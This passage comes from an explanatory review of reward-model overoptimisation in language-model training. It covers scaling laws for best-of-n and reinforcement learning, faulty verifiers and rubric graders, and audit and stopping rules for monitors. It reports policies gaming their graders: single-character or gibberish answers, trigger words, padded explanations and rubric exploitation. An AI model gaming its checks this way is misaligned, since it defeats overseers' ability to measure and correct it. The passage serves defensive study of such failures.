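Their laws relate the oracle's score to how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier an output has become, averaged over the outputs of the new policy. If every output it writes has become 20 times as likely, the divergence is log 20, or about 3. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, and R as the gain in the oracle's average score, they found

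best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the results for each method and reward model. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how soon the gain turns into a loss.

The score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β times that distance. The table uses invented values. For best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.2 put the peak at d = 2.5. For reinforcement learning, α = 0.5 and β = 0.15 put it at about d = 10.3.

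| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 100 | out of reach | 1.55 |
| 20 | 400 | out of reach | 1.01 |

Best-of-n is hard to overdo. In this example, the gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates and falls only to 1.16 with 60,000. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion candidates. Reinforcement learning is easier to overdo. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Training for twice the optimal number of steps would then lose more than a third of the gain in the example. The reward model's score keeps rising, so the training curve doesn't show the loss.

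Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and the law then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The law for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, which matters more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. In the example, reducing β by a sixth would raise the peak by 62% for reinforcement learning and by 20% for best-of-n.

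Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the true score to the policy leaving the range of answers the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but not at lengths far beyond those found there. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones. Random noise in the reward model's scores would not be enough to explain the decline. If each score were the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any apparent gain would be real, so the true score would rise more slowly than the reward model's but never fall.

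Developers often include a penalty in the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the starting policy. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It slowed the policy's movement but did not improve the oracle's score at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates per maths problem looks like the same effect in best-of-n. By the formula above, 400 candidates correspond to a divergence of 5.0 and a distance of 2.2. If the best-of-n law applied here, 100 candidates would give about 98% of the greatest possible gain. That fits Cobbe and colleagues' choice of 100, which they said captured most of the benefit. They also got better results by letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer, probably because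 the others can easily outvote a single solution that fools the verifier.

### How far more comparisons let a policy go

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for how the amount of training data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the oracle, and they trained smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each they found the number of candidates, up to 8,192, at which the oracle's score peaked. With M comparisons, the gain at the peak closely followed

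a + b√(log M),

which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when random errors changed a third of them.

√(log M) grows very slowly, rising by only 40% when the number of comparisons, M, increases 500-fold from 600 to 300,000. The theory behind the curve also suggests that the limit on how far to optimise, expressed as a KL divergence, should grow roughly with log M. The divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many candidates.

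The smooth fit extends below the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues reported, but only about three of the ten models plotted were trained on so few. The number of prompts also rose from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons increased, so the benefit may come partly from more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers. Neither method lets a policy discover new kinds of answer, which is how a policy in training finds a monitor's worst mistakes.

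### Delay, plateau and collapse

Many developers now train policies with a verifier that gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the verifier's random mistakes do less harm than one might expect. Suppose it accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, regardless of what else the answers contain. The average reward is then t for a right answer and f for a wrong one, so training favours right answers whenever t is greater than f. If t is 0.8 and f is 0.2, the difference is 0.6 instead of 1, and learning should be slower but go in the same direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly just slow learning. They can also lower the final result if the training has a fixed length or a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

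A policy can learn to cause a monitor's systematic errors but not its random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by adding them to an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on the faulty verdicts and used the exact verdicts to track the models' real accuracy.

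| Error added to the exact checker | Effect on real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes, at moderate rates | Delay: slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Plateau: accuracy rises, then stalls too low |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapse |

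When the verifier wrongly rejected answers, it did limited harm because the policy could learn to avoid the rejections. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every response written in English. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector.

Wrongly accepting answers was worse than wrongly rejecting them. By about step 50, the verifier that tolerated near misses was approving almost every wrong answer. When all the responses to a problem earn the same reward, the policy gets no signal about which one was better, so it stops learning.

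The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" started with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. A policy rewarded for "python" began writing code it could not run and making up the output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% for this policy, compared with 85.6% for training with the exact checker.

Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation with many three-word triggers. For each trigger, they measured how common it was before training and whether the exact checker scored the responses containing it above or below average. Common triggers led to collapse if those responses were below average and usually to a plateau if they were above average. Rare triggers became more common only if they appeared in good responses.

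The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome well. Egashira and colleagues compared the verifier that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The second verifier made fewer mistakes, but training with it went worse, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

They also tried replacing the faulty verifier with the exact checker at regular intervals. When they did this at one step in ten, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. With the "python" trigger, that frequency only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required the exact checker at every second step. In most cases the policy still used the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then approved everything, so the policy was in effect learning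 only from the exact checker.

### The same mistakes in ranking and in training

A verifier doesn't always need to be better for training than for ranking. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) used the same faulty verifiers for both on grade-school maths problems. Choosing the best of 32 answers with an exact verifier raised the success rate from 21% to 77%. When 10% of the verdicts were flipped at random, the rate rose only to 53%, or 57% of the gain with an exact verifier. A policy trained with the same error rate kept 91% of the gain from exact training verdicts in one run and 106% in another.

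A selection depends on one answer, whereas training averages over thousands of verdicts, so most random mistakes cancel out.

A verifier that checked only the format of the answer was almost useless for selection and kept just 16% to 30% of the gain in training. The policy learned to produce the rewarded format 97% of the time. Hou's experiments used a small model (1 billion parameters) and two seeds, so the exact percentages may differ in other settings.

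### When the more accurate verifier fails

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports systematic errors that were not planted. The system first used fixed rules to compare a policy's answer with the known answer, and passed it to a language-model verifier only if the rules rejected it. The rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected some right answers written in unexpected forms, and did so more often when the answers came from stronger models.

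Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a generative verifier, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On a fixed test set, the share of correct answers it approved rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its approvals that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. They then used it to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, the policy answered 1,000 training questions, and GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human graders, marked the answers.

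For about 450 training iterations the two rewards stayed close. Then the verifier's reward rose sharply, and GPT-4o's reward later fell steeply. The policy had learned to get a reward by answering with a single character such as "{" or with a long stretch of gibberish.

| Used for training | Best average on six maths tests |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0% |
| Rules and the original verifier | 57.3% |
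| Rules and the fine-tuned verifier | 55.6% |

A discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict without writing any reasoning, did much better. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout training, equivalent to about four verdicts in 1,000.

This was a single run, and the discriminative verifier had twice as many parameters as the fine-tuned one. But size is probably not the main reason. Huang and colleagues also tried 13 kinds of nonsense and manipulation on a range of verifiers, and even a discriminative one with 0.5 billion parameters was almost never fooled. A generative verifier that scored best on the fixed test set accepted 22% of wrong answers that opened by claiming to be correct, compared with 0.2% for the discriminative verifier used in the training run. One likely explanation is that such text can steer the reasoning a generative verifier writes before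 its verdict.

The training run with the original, untuned verifier went smoothly, even though the verifier accepted an empty symbol as a correct answer 24% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find this flaw, so a clean run with one policy is not good evidence that a verifier is safe for a stronger one.

### Weak and strong graders

Open-ended answers can't be checked against a known solution, so developers sometimes give a language model a list of requirements, called a rubric, and base the reward on how many the model marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with a weak grader and with a strong one. On medical answers, the weak grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of requirements, and the strong one on 92%.

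Every 25 steps, they took the requirements for which the policy had just started to earn credit and measured the share that all three panel members said it had not met. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% during the medical training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The undeserved share of credit may have risen because real progress slowed, even if the policy wasn't finding more mistakes to exploit. If the policy gains 39 undeserved credits and 61 deserved ones in one period, then 39 and 21 in a later one, the undeserved share goes from 39% to 65%. Whatever the cause, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving at the end.

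Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, but the weak grader made about seven times as many.

A stronger grader also can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Judges who did not see the rubric preferred the original policy to the one trained with the strong grader. The trained policy's answers were more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

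Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that needs no grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or near the end of training. Measuring the gap takes little compute and would help decide when to look more closely, but four runs on one type of policy are not much evidence, and the gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

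### Can an audit predict the damage?

Egashira and colleagues found that the starting error rate didn't predict the outcome. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found two measurements that predict it better. Their model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action by naming which of ten features mattered, such as the agent's role or the tool it used. A program could identify those features exactly. The true score combines precision, the share of named features that matter, with recall, the share of necessary features that are named.

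They then trained the model on degraded copies of this checker. One copy checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. If three features matter, an explanation that names eight, including those three, gets a perfect score from this copy, but its precision is 3/8 and its true score is about 0.55.

The policy learned to do this. Its average number of named features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and on new cases the degraded checker gave it a score of 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

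Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues had measured each checker's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. They also recorded whether it tended to overrate or underrate explanations. Where the table gives two results, they come from different seeds.

| Checker used as the reward | Selection error | Steps with no learning signal, of 150 | True score after training |
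|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Are the named features enough? | 0.21 | 68, 51 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall only | 0.13 | 75 | 0.69 |
| Is the decision right? | 0.50 | 137 | 0.71 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.04 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.14 | 0 | 0.68, 0.65 |

The checker that looked only at the decision soon gave every explanation the maximum score, so the policy stopped learning. A language-model judge did no harm. It ranked explanations well but tended to score them too low, and the policy trained with it reached 0.87.

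The loss compared with exact training was roughly

c × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal,

where c was 1.81 for checkers that overrate and 0.77 for those that underrate. For the same amount of misranking, overrating was therefore more than twice as harmful. When the researchers repeated the experiments with different software, the constants came out at 0.57 and 0.18. The checkers that overrated were still the more damaging, but the size of the damage was much smaller and five attempts to explain the difference failed. An audit like this can help to choose between two verifiers, but it can't yet say how much a policy will lose.

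The audit also works only if it includes the kind of answer the policy will later exploit. The test explanations here included padded ones, so the audit could show that a checker rewarded padding. To find the weakness in Huang and colleagues' generative verifier, an engineer would have had to think of testing "{" as an answer to a maths question.

### A better policy can make a worse monitor

A monitor may also lose accuracy even when the policy isn't exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that, without a reference answer, rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong generator's. This may be because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are subtler.

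Assume that this verifier accepts 90% of right answers throughout, and that the generator improves from being right 30% of the time to 70%.

| Generator | Wrong answers rejected | Approved answers that are right | Gain over an unchecked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 30% of the time | 68% | 55% | 25 points |
| Right 70%, same verifier accuracy | 68% | 87% | 17 points |
| Right 70%, with the fall in accuracy | 17% | 72% | 2 points |

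A verifier that was clearly useful at the start of training would be nearly useless by the end, even though a larger share of its approvals would be correct.

The fall from 68% to 17% came from comparing different generators, not from following one through training. Gupta and Joshi therefore only hypothesize that the same decline occurs during reinforcement learning for verifiers that have a reference answer. There is direct evidence of a decline during training when the policy creates its own rewards. In one run that counted the policy's most common answer as correct, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

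Gao and colleagues found no sign that stronger policies are harder to judge. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its highest oracle score at almost the same distance from its starting point as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the reward model's score and the oracle's was almost the same. But they compared only two sizes, and their oracle was itself a reward model, which may have missed subtle mistakes.

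### What readiness requires here

Training changes the policy, so a threshold certified on fixed cases beforehand describes only the earlier policy. Zhou and Tao (2026) add, in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, that a near-zero reading from a monitor used in training does not show that the policy is behaving well. Before using a monitor as a reward, a team therefore needs a way to get fresh labels for the current policy's outputs, an independent oracle to check a sample of them, and a rule for when to stop.

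The case for fresh labels follows from the law for reinforcement learning. Suppose the team stops k times to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers, and covers a distance of d/k each time. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain increases by

βd log k.

In the earlier example, covering a distance of 10 in one round gained 1.55. Four rounds of 2.5 would gain 0.91 each, or 3.6 in total. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and it cannot hold for very short rounds. It is still plausible that several shorter rounds gain more than one long one, because each new reward model is trained on the kinds of answer that the previous one had begun to score wrongly.

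The oracle can be an exact check, a person or a much stronger model, but it must be able to catch mistakes that the monitor misses. Adding more judges may not help, because their mistakes overlap. Even a stronger judge can be fooled. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where a policy's outputs fooled both the judge that trained it and the stronger judge meant to check it. People should therefore review some of the oracle's verdicts. For open-ended answers, at least some checks should assess whether the answer is good without using the rubric.

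It makes sense to sample mainly from the outputs that the monitor approves, because training will reinforce those. Suppose that 5% of them are wrong at the start, and that the team checks 200 at each of 20 checkpoints and stops if it finds 20 or more wrong. If the true share stays at 5%, the chance of a false alarm across all 20 checkpoints is about 5%. If the share rises to 15%, a single check has about a 98% chance of catching it. If it rises only to 10%, the chance is about even at each check. The 20 checks require 4,000 labels in total, far fewer than the rewards the monitor gives out.

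The checks need to begin early. The verifier that tolerated near misses was approving almost everything by step 50, which a check every 25 steps, but not every 100, would have caught in time. The generative verifier, however, seemed fine for 450 iterations. In another set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit biases planted in a judge. In one study, training with the same judge collapsed for 5 of 10 seeds, so a successful pilot run doesn't make it safe to skip the checks in the next run.

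The team should also stop training the policy if the oracle's score falls at two checks in a row while the monitor's score keeps rising. It can then go back to the checkpoint with the highest oracle score, confirm that score on new cases, and label a fresh batch of outputs from the policy that fooled the monitor. After retraining the monitor, the team needs to test it again on outputs that were not in that batch.

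The monitor will probably need more than one round of retraining. Gupta and Joshi report that training judges on known tricks prevented collapse in the runs tested, but a new search still found tricks that worked 9% to 31% of the time. If the team can't keep checking the monitor, it can still use it to choose among a few dozen answers, provided the monitor passes a test for that use. Choosing among 30 answers gives a KL divergence of only 2.4 and leaves the policy itself unchanged.
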